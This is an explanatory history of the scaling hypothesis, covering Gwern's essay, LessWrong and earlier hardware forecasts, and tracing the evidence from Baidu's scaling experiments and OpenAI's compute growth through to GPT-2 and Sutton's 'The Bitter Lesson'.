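# The scaling hypothesis on LessWrong and in Gwern's writing, and its influence on AI developers

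## What the scaling hypothesis claims and who argued for it

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks become generally capable when developers make them much larger and train them on much more data. It mainly concerns language models, which learn by predicting text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. In its strongest form, it implies that human-level artificial intelligence needs no further scientific breakthrough, only more computing power, data and money. Few AI researchers believed this in 2019 and 2020. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) is the best-known argument for the hypothesis. Some users of the internet forum LessWrong also argued for it, as did some researchers at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT.

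### How a language model learns

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in numbers that stand for words, multiplies and adds them in layer after layer, and outputs other numbers. The parameters start out random, and training changes them a little at a time. The network makes a prediction, a formula scores how wrong it was, and a procedure called gradient descent calculates which way to nudge each parameter to make that prediction slightly better. This repeats for billions of examples. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that prompted Gwern's essay, has 175 billion parameters.

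A language model's task is always to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, give the example "the cat jumped on the", where a good predictor can infer a lot about the next word from the earlier ones. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Because the text itself supplies the right answer, no human has to label anything, and a developer can train on as much of the internet as the available computers can process.

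Researchers call this first, general stage pretraining. Later stages, chiefly reinforcement learning, build on it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says reinforcement learning teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

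Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It grows with the size of the network and the amount of text, and a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. Researchers often use a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ per second. Gwern puts GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is the same quantity.

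### Loss, perplexity, bits and nats

Loss is the average error of the model's predictions. For each token, one looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and takes the negative logarithm. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and the loss climbs as the probability shrinks. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reads that sentence from the first word on:

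| Next word | Probability the model gave it | Loss in bits | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| really | 1/8 | 3 | 2.08 |
| like | 1/2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 1/4 | 2 | 1.39 |
| Average | | 2 | 1.39 |

The two right-hand columns hold the same information. Bits use base-2 logarithms and nats use natural logarithms, so 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. Perplexity converts the same average into a number of options, which is 4 whether calculated as 2² from bits or e^1.39 from nats. This means the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words.

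Researchers measure loss on text kept out of training, since a model could score well on its training text by memorising it. To compare models, they must use the same test text and split it into tokens the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists this requirement among the obvious difficulties in using perplexity to compare companies.

In his essay, Gwern overstates how much the loss fell from GPT-2 to its successor, GPT-3, because he compares figures in different units. He concludes that it halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73. But he got the first figure by taking a base-2 logarithm, so it is in bits, while the second comes from an OpenAI formula in nats. With both in nats, the loss fell by about a quarter, from about 2.3 to 1.73.

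### Three claims under one name

People who argue about the scaling hypothesis often run three claims together.

The first claim is that loss falls predictably with scale. A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to a model's size, data or training compute. It is usually a power law: loss = a × C^(−k), where C is the compute and a and k are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. According to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, the earliest such measurements, across vision, language and audio, gave values of k from 0.07 to 0.35. Ten times the scale therefore cuts loss by about 15% at the low end of that range and about 55% at the high end. Each further cut of the same proportion requires another tenfold increase in scale, which is why discussions of scaling turn so quickly to money. This claim is easy to test by training a bigger model and checking whether its loss falls on the curve.

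The second claim is that lower loss brings general ability. Text is about the world, so a program that predicts text very well must somehow represent the world that the text describes. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite an interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said, "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". Pachocki, OpenAI's current chief scientist, still reasons similarly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the many techniques of modern AI as mostly ways to harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

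The third claim is that general ability needs no major new idea beyond a scalable architecture. An architecture is the way a network's layers connect. The GPT models use the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and which runs efficiently on large numbers of chips.

The first claim can be true even if the second is false. Loss is an average over every token, and some of what people mean by understanding barely affects it. Gwern gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that always gets the pronoun right beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. Believers value the last small reductions in loss because they think the hard problems lie there. A sceptic can reply that if understanding lowers loss so little, a network might get the same reduction more easily by memorising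 more names and stock phrases, and its loss curve would look just as smooth. Gwern himself raised the doubt that training might keep improving the model's grasp of surface patterns and its store of facts without ever producing anything like reasoning.

The curve also doesn't show which ability arrives at which loss. Gwern writes in his essay that he knows of nobody who predicted quantitatively where GPT-3's abilities would appear. Six years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, made the same complaint about OpenAI's newly published loss figures, in a remark that Mowshowitz quotes. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's main objection is that no experiment can refute a claim that unspecified new abilities will emerge at an unspecified time.

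They add that some of the sudden jumps may come from the scoring, a point they take from Schaeffer and colleagues (2023). Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit answer and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time passes about 11% of the questions, at 90% it passes 35%, and at 99% it passes 90%. Steady improvement on individual digits therefore produces a sharp rise in the score. This is a fair objection to describing emergence as mysterious. It weakens the second claim less, because a model that passes 90% of the questions can do the sums, whether or not anyone predicted it.

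The third claim can fail even if the first two hold. The curve might reach human-level prediction only at a size that nobody can afford, or only with more text than exists. A new idea would then be necessary in practice, even if the formula were correct. Ability might also come from somewhere other than pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly the same. They scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier.

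So lowering the loss is clearly not the only way to improve a model. Whether this is evidence against the hypothesis depends on what counts as a major new idea. A defender can reply that reinforcement learning is an old, simple method that also improves with compute, and that it works on language models only because they have already learned so much in pretraining. Raschka makes the second point, and notes how well loss still tracks the performance users perceive. But if every new technique can be counted as one more thing to scale, the hypothesis is less definite than its supporters tend to admit.

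### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The full claim, which Gwern calls the strong scaling hypothesis, is that once researchers have a scalable architecture, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks and so much data. He argues that a powerful network is a weak one made bigger, in the same way that a human brain looks much like a scaled-up primate brain.

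Gwern attributed what he called the weak scaling hypothesis to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. It holds that general intelligence requires the right algorithms, which researchers have to find piece by piece, as if they were rebuilding a mammalian brain one module at a time. Each piece can then be scaled up. On this view, compute also matters a good deal, partly because it helps researchers find the algorithms, and no special ingredient separates humans from rats. Someone who holds the weak hypothesis can therefore accept every published scaling law and still dispute the third claim.

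The disagreement affects how a laboratory should spend its money. If it believes the strong hypothesis, it should put its money into one enormous training run as soon as the loss curve looks trustworthy. If it believes the weak one, it should pay for many research teams and save the big spending for methods already shown to work. Gwern thought DeepMind had treated AlphaZero, its program for board games, this way, and he expected that approach to take another decade or two. He was judging DeepMind's view from outside, and in a footnote he attributes it specifically to Demis Hassabis, the company's head, and says he is unsure what Shane Legg, a co-founder, thought by then.

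Rushing and Gomez-Lavin define the weak and strong scaling hypotheses differently from Gwern. Their weak hypothesis is only that loss follows a power law, and their strong one is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls.

### Gwern, LessWrong and the question of influence

Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, founded the discussion forum LessWrong in 2009. It is the main meeting place of the rationalist community, a loose network of people who want to reason better about uncertain questions and who have worried about powerful AI for much longer than most. Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of an independent researcher in that community. He often comments on LessWrong and publishes long, heavily annotated essays on his own website, on subjects from statistics and genetics to machine learning. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he recalls that between 2004 and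 2010 he was highly sceptical of the people who forecast AI from trends in computing power, whose arguments struck him as numerology, and he concedes that they were right.

Gwern's own account suggests that writing of this kind described what some people at OpenAI already believed, rather than persuading them. He says that Google Brain and DeepMind did not believe in the hypothesis the way that "Sutskever, Amodei and others" at OpenAI did. (Dario Amodei led research there and later co-founded Anthropic.) He also credits earlier believers, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who was extrapolating from hardware in the 1990s. Gwern wrote his essay in response to GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, so the essay cannot have led OpenAI to build the model.

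The essay could still have influenced people elsewhere. Gwern complained that the other laboratories had the hardware, budgets and people, and lacked only the conviction. The essay might have given some of that conviction to a research manager at a rival company, an investor, or a student deciding what to work on. Good evidence of this would be a developer's statement that the essay changed a decision, or a plan that changed after somebody read it, with no better explanation for the change. Agreement with the essay is weak evidence by itself, because people who look at the same graphs can reach the same conclusion independently.

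Branwen's essay is dated 28 May 2020, but he has kept revising it. The current text includes a tally of rival models as of 26 October 2020, a footnote from December 2020 and an editorial note from October 2025, so a sentence in it may have been written months or years after the essay's date.

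## Before 2019: forecasts from computing power and early beliefs inside the laboratories

The argument that AI mainly needs better computers is decades older than GPT-3. Its best-known advocate was Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI programs improve at about the same pace as the computers available to researchers. He predicted that computers able to match the brain would be cheap in the 2020s.

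### Forecasts from hardware

Moravec measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. He based his estimate of the brain's power on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job and he knew how much computing they needed. The retina checks about a million points for edges or motion, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina would take about 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He checked this estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had just beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Its chess chips were equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for a brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his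 brainpower to chess.

By the late 1990s computer performance was doubling about every year. If that continued, Hans Moravec predicted, home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He attributed AI's poor record to a lack of computing power. General computing power had grown a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers were short of money and kept buying cheaper machines, so they stayed at about 1 MIPS throughout. Moravec had been too optimistic before. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* offered a route to human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

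Moravec's 1998 hardware forecast has held up well if each arithmetic operation counts as an instruction, since a gaming graphics card of the mid-2020s performs roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second. But that card would need about a century to perform the 3 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3. Moravec partly anticipated this problem, as he expected robots to get their skills from factory supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots. A computer 1,000 times as powerful as the graphics card could train GPT-3 in about five weeks.

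His larger mistake was to think AI would have to wait until computing power was cheap. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the brain, but he thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person. The laboratories went ahead while computing power was still expensive.

The economist Robin Hanson found a weak point in Moravec's evidence. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) pointed out that progress had followed hardware in chess, speech and image recognition, but that many AI researchers avoided these fields because they thought computing power was the limit there. They had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much the program knew, so it was unclear why faster chips would help. Moravec replied that human common sense needs both enormous computing power and enormous accumulated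 knowledge, and he conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got vastly more power. Language models later got much of that knowledge from text that people had already written. Hanson's distinction then mattered less, because the models needed computing power to turn the text into knowledge they could use.

Hanson also asked whether Moravec would fire most AI researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec worked out an example in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary machines reach human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with the same total budget would have enough computing power in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do all the necessary trial and error. The question is an early version of the choice between one enormous training run and many research teams.

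In the same exchange, the commentator Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was a fair sample of the brain. His rough estimate was 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's. With yearly doubling, however, a hundredfold underestimate delays the forecast by less than seven years, so people who believed in the trend worried little about the details of the brain.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, brought this kind of forecast to a much wider public. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. This gave 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. But Kurzweil did not hold the strong scaling hypothesis. He called hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and thought the most compelling way to get the software was to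 scan a brain in fine detail and copy its design. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he gave a later date, 2029, for the software.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, took up the forecast after reading a book by Kurzweil around 2001. In a 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI and 2028 as the mean, with a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. He also expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020; one did so in 2022. At the end of 2011 he kept the same dates and also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human breadth). According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he still gives even odds for 2028, though now for an agent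 that can do the mental tasks most people typically do.

Legg explained his reasoning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023. If computing power and data both grow exponentially, algorithms that can use more of them become increasingly valuable, so somebody will probably find such algorithms. And by the 2020s, a model could train on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. In 2009 he had put more emphasis on the algorithms themselves. He wrote that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any more, and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. He expected to learn a good deal from the brain, which he thought contained a reinforcement-learning system that researchers already partly understood, and he guessed that some future network would perform the function of the cortex. Legg wrote this the year before he co-founded DeepMind, and it is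 very close to the weak scaling hypothesis that Gwern later attributed to the company.

### Why Gwern and Yudkowsky expected insight to matter more

Moravec's paper almost immediately reached the people who later gathered on LessWrong. In *ANNOUNCEMENT* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom posted its abstract to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. Gwern read Moravec and Kurzweil in the mid-2000s and followed Legg's blog, but he was sceptical at first. In *Gwern — Anonymous writer who predicted AI trajectory on $12K/year salary* (2024), he told Patel that he could not see how owning a computer as powerful as a brain would produce the right algorithm, which he had assumed would take deep mathematical insight.

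Gwern changed his mind gradually. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that ran on two graphics chips, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and he wondered whether this was an isolated success or what Moravec and Legg had predicted. Over the following years he noticed that datasets and models kept growing, that researchers were using more chips, and that the same kind of network kept succeeding at new problems. He now blames part of his mistake on how researchers write papers. They present a discovery as the product of careful thought and leave out the trial and error, so readers underestimate how much computing went into it. He says that the idea behind ResNets, the 2015 design that made very deep networks practical, had been published as early as 1988. It worked, but at such a small scale that people forgot about it.

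Yudkowsky had argued in print that AI needed insight, not just more computing power. His 2007 post *Artificial Addition*, published on Overcoming Bias, the blog from which LessWrong grew, imagines a world where nobody understands arithmetic and engineers build calculators by storing one sum at a time. One expert in the story says that calculators have failed only because they lack the computing power of a brain. This expert uses Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, to predict success on 27 April 2031, between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning. The engineers' real problem is that they don't understand addition, and once they do, a tiny machine will be enough. The story is an effective parody of forecasts like Moravec's, but its example has aged awkwardly, since GPT-3 later learned some arithmetic just from predicting text.

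His 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* is more careful. In it he called the idea that large computers are what makes AI possible "an extremely questionable assumption". He wrote that futurists talk about hardware because they can measure it, while nobody can draw a neat graph of progress in understanding. But he also argued that better hardware reduces the understanding a builder needs. The extreme case is natural selection, which produced human intelligence by brute force, with no understanding. Yudkowsky therefore allowed that something like the scaling hypothesis might work, but he thought it would be a bad way to succeed, because extra computing power makes an AI easier to build without making it easier to build safely.

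Yudkowsky's concern about safety also shaped what his colleagues worked on. In a 2009 post that a LessWrong user later shared as *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, Legg wrote that the Singularity Institute, the research organisation Yudkowsky had co-founded, seemed to him to trust only a centrally coordinated effort towards a provably correct design. Proving a design correct requires understanding it in detail, which is difficult with a very large trained network.

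The belief that AI required new insights was common well outside this circle. Armstrong and Sotala sorted predictions about AI into types in 2012, and one of their examples was the physicist David Deutsch's claim that AI requires a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology.

Some people in the community disagreed. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), the LessWrong user Jacob Cannell argued that the brain is mostly one general learning system, and that deep learning was on course to reproduce it. In *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016), Paul Christiano, a researcher close to Yudkowsky's circle who joined OpenAI in 2017, wrote that people could conceivably build AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and argued that safety researchers should plan for that case. His argument needed only a reasonable chance of this, so he did not have to predict that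 scaling would work.

### Speech recognition at Baidu

Some researchers had meanwhile come to believe in scale through their own experiments. In December 2014 Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, gave a talk on a neural network that translated between languages. He told the audience that success was guaranteed with a large dataset and a very big network. He had modest tasks in mind, ones a person can do in a tenth of a second. He reasoned that neurons are slow enough to allow only about ten steps in that time, so a large network with ten layers should be able to do the same tasks.

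Dario Amodei came to AI from biophysics in the same year, when he joined the Chinese company Baidu to work on speech recognition. In 2023 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that he had tried the simplest experiments he could think of, such as adding layers, training for longer and adding data. He saw very consistent patterns and, as a newcomer, didn't realise that others weren't thinking this way. At first he assumed the patterns applied only to speech, but he says he changed his mind partly because of Sutskever, whom he met shortly before OpenAI began in 2015. Sutskever told him, "The models, they just want to learn."

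The only source for that remark is Amodei's recollection eight years later. The speech experiments are better documented, because Amodei and his colleagues published them in 2015 in *Deep Speech 2*. They trained their system on between 120 and 12,000 hours of recorded speech, and each tenfold increase in data cut the share of words the system got wrong by about 40%.

Two years later, after Amodei had left, Joel Hestness and eight colleagues at Baidu tested whether other tasks behaved the same way. Their paper, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), covers translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. For each task they cut the training data into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before. On every subset they trained networks of many sizes and kept the one that did best on held-out data. They then plotted the error of these networks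 against the amount of data.

In all four areas, the error followed a power law over a wide range of dataset sizes, with exponents from 0.07 to 0.35. For images and speech the exponent was about 0.3, so ten times the data roughly halved the error. For translation it was about 0.13, so the same increase cut the error by about a quarter. Word-level language modelling improved most slowly, with an exponent of about 0.07 and a cut of about 15%. The paper would not have led a reader in 2017 to expect language models to benefit most from scale.

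Hestness and colleagues also found that a better architecture lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper. If that holds in general, a better architecture gives a one-time gain, while more data keeps reducing error. The results were good evidence that error falls predictably with scale, and some evidence that architecture matters less than researchers supposed. However, the study compared only a few architectures, and each network did a single narrow task, so the results did not measure general ability. Existing theory also could not explain the exponents, since it mostly predicted much steeper curves, with exponents of 0.5 or 1.

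Gwern told Patel that the paper should have been the most important of the year. He thinks people overlooked it because it had no immediate use and they were busy discussing Transformers and AlphaZero.

### OpenAI's need for computing, 2016 to 2018

The best evidence from the time of what OpenAI's leaders believed is their emails with Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder who later sued the company. The emails became public in 2024, some as exhibits in the lawsuit and others on OpenAI's website. In September 2016 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told Musk that Microsoft had offered $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. Musk objected to the publicity that Microsoft wanted in return.

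In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Until recently, he said, a large computer cluster had only let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, so universities could still compete with Google. Now hundreds of chips could work on one experiment, and the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete was 10 to 100 times larger. He wanted ten times as many graphics chips within a month or two. He gave the example of a program that played the video game Dota.

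A month later he emailed Musk a longer argument. He wrote that neural networks, the oldest and simplest idea in AI, had been right all along and had only needed modern hardware, and that no amount of cleverness would produce AGI if computers were too slow. But he also said that several key ideas were still missing, such as how to make a system curious or able to apply what it has learned to a new situation. He expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware to run the right experiments in a week or so. This is the "build it and they will come" argument that Gwern had dismissed when Moravec made it. It's much weaker than the strong scaling hypothesis because it leaves room for missing ideas.

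Sutskever was asking a funder for money, which gave him a reason to stress hardware. But Musk drew the same conclusion and used it against OpenAI. In December 2018, after leaving the board, he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that the company needed billions a year immediately. Both men made these arguments at least a year before Gwern's essay.

OpenAI made part of this case in public in May 2018, when Amodei and Danny Hernandez published the blog post *AI and Compute*. They estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, in 2017. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, the traditional pace of chip improvement, it would have grown about sevenfold. Most of the difference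 arose because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them, which Moravec had thought unlikely. They estimated that training AlphaGo Zero took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, about half of what GPT-3 later took. Gwern quotes this estimate in *The Scaling Hypothesis*.

Amodei and Hernandez thought the growth in training compute was a reason to prepare for much more capable systems, but their graph does not show how much better a system gets when its training compute doubles. Yudkowsky had interpreted AlphaGo Zero differently in October 2017. He took it as evidence for his side in a long argument with Hanson, because a simple design with no human games to learn from had surpassed centuries of accumulated Go knowledge. He noted that it played on only four of Google's AI chips. Its training, however, had used more computing than that of any other system on OpenAI's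 graph.

Language models played a small part in this, but OpenAI had begun to notice them. In 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that one of its units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, though they had not trained it to do so. Gwern attributes this "sentiment neuron" to GPT-1, which came later, in June 2018, according to slides from the chip conference Hot Chips (2024). Amodei told Patel that GPT-1 was what really convinced him about language, because the same model could do many other tasks with a little extra training.

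### Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute"

Amodei says he also wrote these ideas down at the time. In February 2026 he described the document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", to Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Its claim was that clever new methods matter very little and that only a few things matter much. He thinks he listed seven:

1. the amount of raw computing power
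2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, and how broad a range it covers
4. how long the training lasts
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal in reinforcement learning
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable during training

The list is less extreme than its title. Breadth of data, for instance, is a substantial requirement, and Amodei says models trained on narrow collections of text did not generalise well. The last two items cover a good deal of technical skill. The document also discussed robotics and the reinforcement learning behind programs for Go and Dota, and was not mainly about language models.

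Amodei appears never to have published the document, so the list rests on his memory about eight years later. The document's date is also uncertain. He places it in 2017 but says GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote it, which would mean mid-2018. He may have meant that GPT-1 was new inside OpenAI, since he also remembers Radford working on it in 2017. He says Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", from March 2019, came a couple of years later, which also fits the earlier date. Either way, the document predates Gwern's essay by about two years or more. It would be stronger evidence if outsiders could read it, because Amodei has since built a company on scaling and may well remember his early views as clearer than they were.

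Amodei told Patel, though, that when he first saw the scaling in 2019, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that it would work out. This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 statement that he had formed his view gradually between 2014 and 2017, unless the two remarks are about different things. He may have been confident by 2017 that bigger models would keep improving, but still unsure in 2019 whether they would improve enough to match human experts. He had read Kurzweil and some of Yudkowsky's early writing around 2005, and Legg told Patel that he and Amodei had known each other since about then. But the forecasts had persuaded neither Amodei nor Gwern. AI of that kind looked far away to Amodei then, and he went into the field only after AlexNet.

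## GPT-2, "The Bitter Lesson" and the first language-model scaling laws, 2019 to early 2020

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. Amodei helped make it, and was probably referring to it when he told Patel that he first saw the scaling in 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, each more than ten times the figure for GPT-1. OpenAI changed little else, so most of the difference between the two models came from size and data.

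### Tasks without task-specific training

In 2018, researchers usually prepared a language model for a task in two steps. They pretrained it on general text, then trained it again on thousands of labelled examples of that task, such as answering questions about a passage. With GPT-2, researchers skipped the second step and gave the model text that a good answer would naturally continue. To get a summary of an article, they typed "TL;DR:" after it and let the model continue. Researchers call this zero-shot use.

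Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, explained why they thought this could work. People writing on the internet often perform tasks in passing. One passage in the training data quotes a politician's remark in French and then translates it into English. A model that can translate will predict the second half better, so training on next-word prediction also rewards learning to translate. They guessed that a large enough network would learn many tasks this way, without anybody choosing them in advance.

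That required varied text. Most earlier language models had learned from a single kind, such as news or Wikipedia. Much larger scrapes of the web existed, but a lot of their text was gibberish. OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, and kept only links with a score of at least three, as a simple sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. The result, WebText, had about 8 million documents.

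The team trained four models of different sizes on it. Two of the tests show what size did:

| Parameters | LAMBADA, accuracy | LAMBADA, perplexity | Children's Book Test, common nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | 35.1 | 87.7% |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 15.6 | 92.4% |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 10.9 | 93.5% |
| 1,542 million | 63.2% | 8.6 | 93.3% |

In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage that people can complete only if they have read much of the preceding text. The best previous perplexity on it was 99. In the Children's Book Test, a model chooses which of ten words is missing from a story. Scores on it level off slightly below the human score of 96%, and the largest model does no better than the second-largest.

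GPT-2's top LAMBADA accuracy also depended partly on a filter the researchers added. Without it, the model scored 52.7%, mostly because it predicted words that could continue the sentence but not end it. Excluding common function words from its answers raised accuracy to 63.2%, above the previous record of 59.2%.

GPT-2 was mediocre at practical tasks, but it was surprising that it could do them at all. On a reading-comprehension test, it matched or beat three of four baseline systems without training on the more than 127,000 examples those systems had used. It could also translate a little from French, badly, even though OpenAI had tried to filter non-English pages out of the training data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

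All four models still underfitted WebText, meaning that their predictions on held-out pages were still improving when training stopped. This result was less conspicuous than others, but it was the most suggestive for anyone thinking about scale. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that it expected performance to increase further with more compute and data.

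Most people learned of GPT-2 through the samples in that announcement, above all a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which OpenAI disclosed was the best of ten attempts. The model produced reasonable text about half the time on popular subjects and did worse on technical ones. It sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI withheld the full model until November because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam, and released smaller versions in the meantime.

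### Sutton's argument from the history of AI

A month after GPT-2, Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay now often cited as a founding text of the scaling hypothesis. Sutton concluded from 70 years of research that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

He attributed the pattern to the short length of research projects. Computing gets exponentially cheaper, but a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of it during the few years of one project, so the quickest way to get better results is to build in what people know about the problem. This is satisfying and works at first, but it tends to complicate the program in ways that make extra computing harder to use. Progress then levels off, and someone using a simpler method and much more computing gets better results.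 The lesson is bitter because the researchers who were overtaken had been defending their own insight into the problem.

Sutton gave four cases. In chess, the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes with neural networks.

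These are good examples, but Sutton picked them knowing how they had turned out, and the winning systems contained more human knowledge than he allowed. Chess experts helped tune how Deep Blue evaluated positions. Image networks use convolution, which builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton mentioned convolution but treated it as a small exception. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week that researchers still used human ingenuity, but now to design the network.

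Sutton's claim is also weaker than the strong scaling hypothesis. He ranked kinds of method but did not say that any existing architecture would become generally intelligent if enlarged, so one can accept the whole essay and still believe that the right general method has yet to be found. He named search alongside learning as a method that keeps improving with computation, so AlphaZero, which combines them, illustrates his point better than GPT-2 does. DeepMind's approach, as Gwern described it, fits the essay at least as well as OpenAI's does. Like Moravec, Sutton relied on computing getting cheaper, whereas the strong hypothesis is a reason to spend a great deal on it now.

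Sutton did not mention language models in "The Bitter Lesson". In 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that he doubted they were a good example of the bitter lesson, because they learn from what people have written. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

### How rationalist writers read GPT-2

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog, Slate Star Codex, was among the most widely read in the community, was the first prominent rationalist to write about GPT-2. *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (Alexander, 2019), posted four days after the announcement, discussed a sample in which GPT-2 continued a sentence about Legolas and Gimli attacking some orcs. The model added Aragorn, Gandalf and the Ring, which the prompt had not mentioned, and the good side won and made speeches. But the story was inconsistent. Gimli was in the middle of the battle but had not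 taken part in it, and there seemed to be two Rings.

Alexander thought GPT-2's writing read like a dream, and that this was not a coincidence. According to a theory popular in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next, and builds a model of the world in order to predict well. GPT-2 does the same with text. Alexander tried several explanations for the resemblance and admitted that he did not understand some of them. He ended with the simplest, that bad prediction machines may just sound like this, since a sleeping brain predicts less well than a waking one and GPT-2 predicts less well than either.

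If that is right, a better predictor would write more coherent text. Alexander drew the conclusion the next day in *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*. GPT-2 had learned to translate and summarise without anyone setting out to teach it to, much as a brain learns many different things. He expected a version with resources closer to a brain's to perform more like a brain.

A machine-learning researcher wrote to Alexander that GPT-2 was still only a statistical pattern matcher that blended up the internet. Alexander answered that so are people. In his example, a careless plagiarist copies a sentence about mitochondria word for word, a careful one changes some of the words, and a very careful one keeps only the idea, which nobody calls plagiarism. He thought GPT-2 and people were at different points on the same scale.

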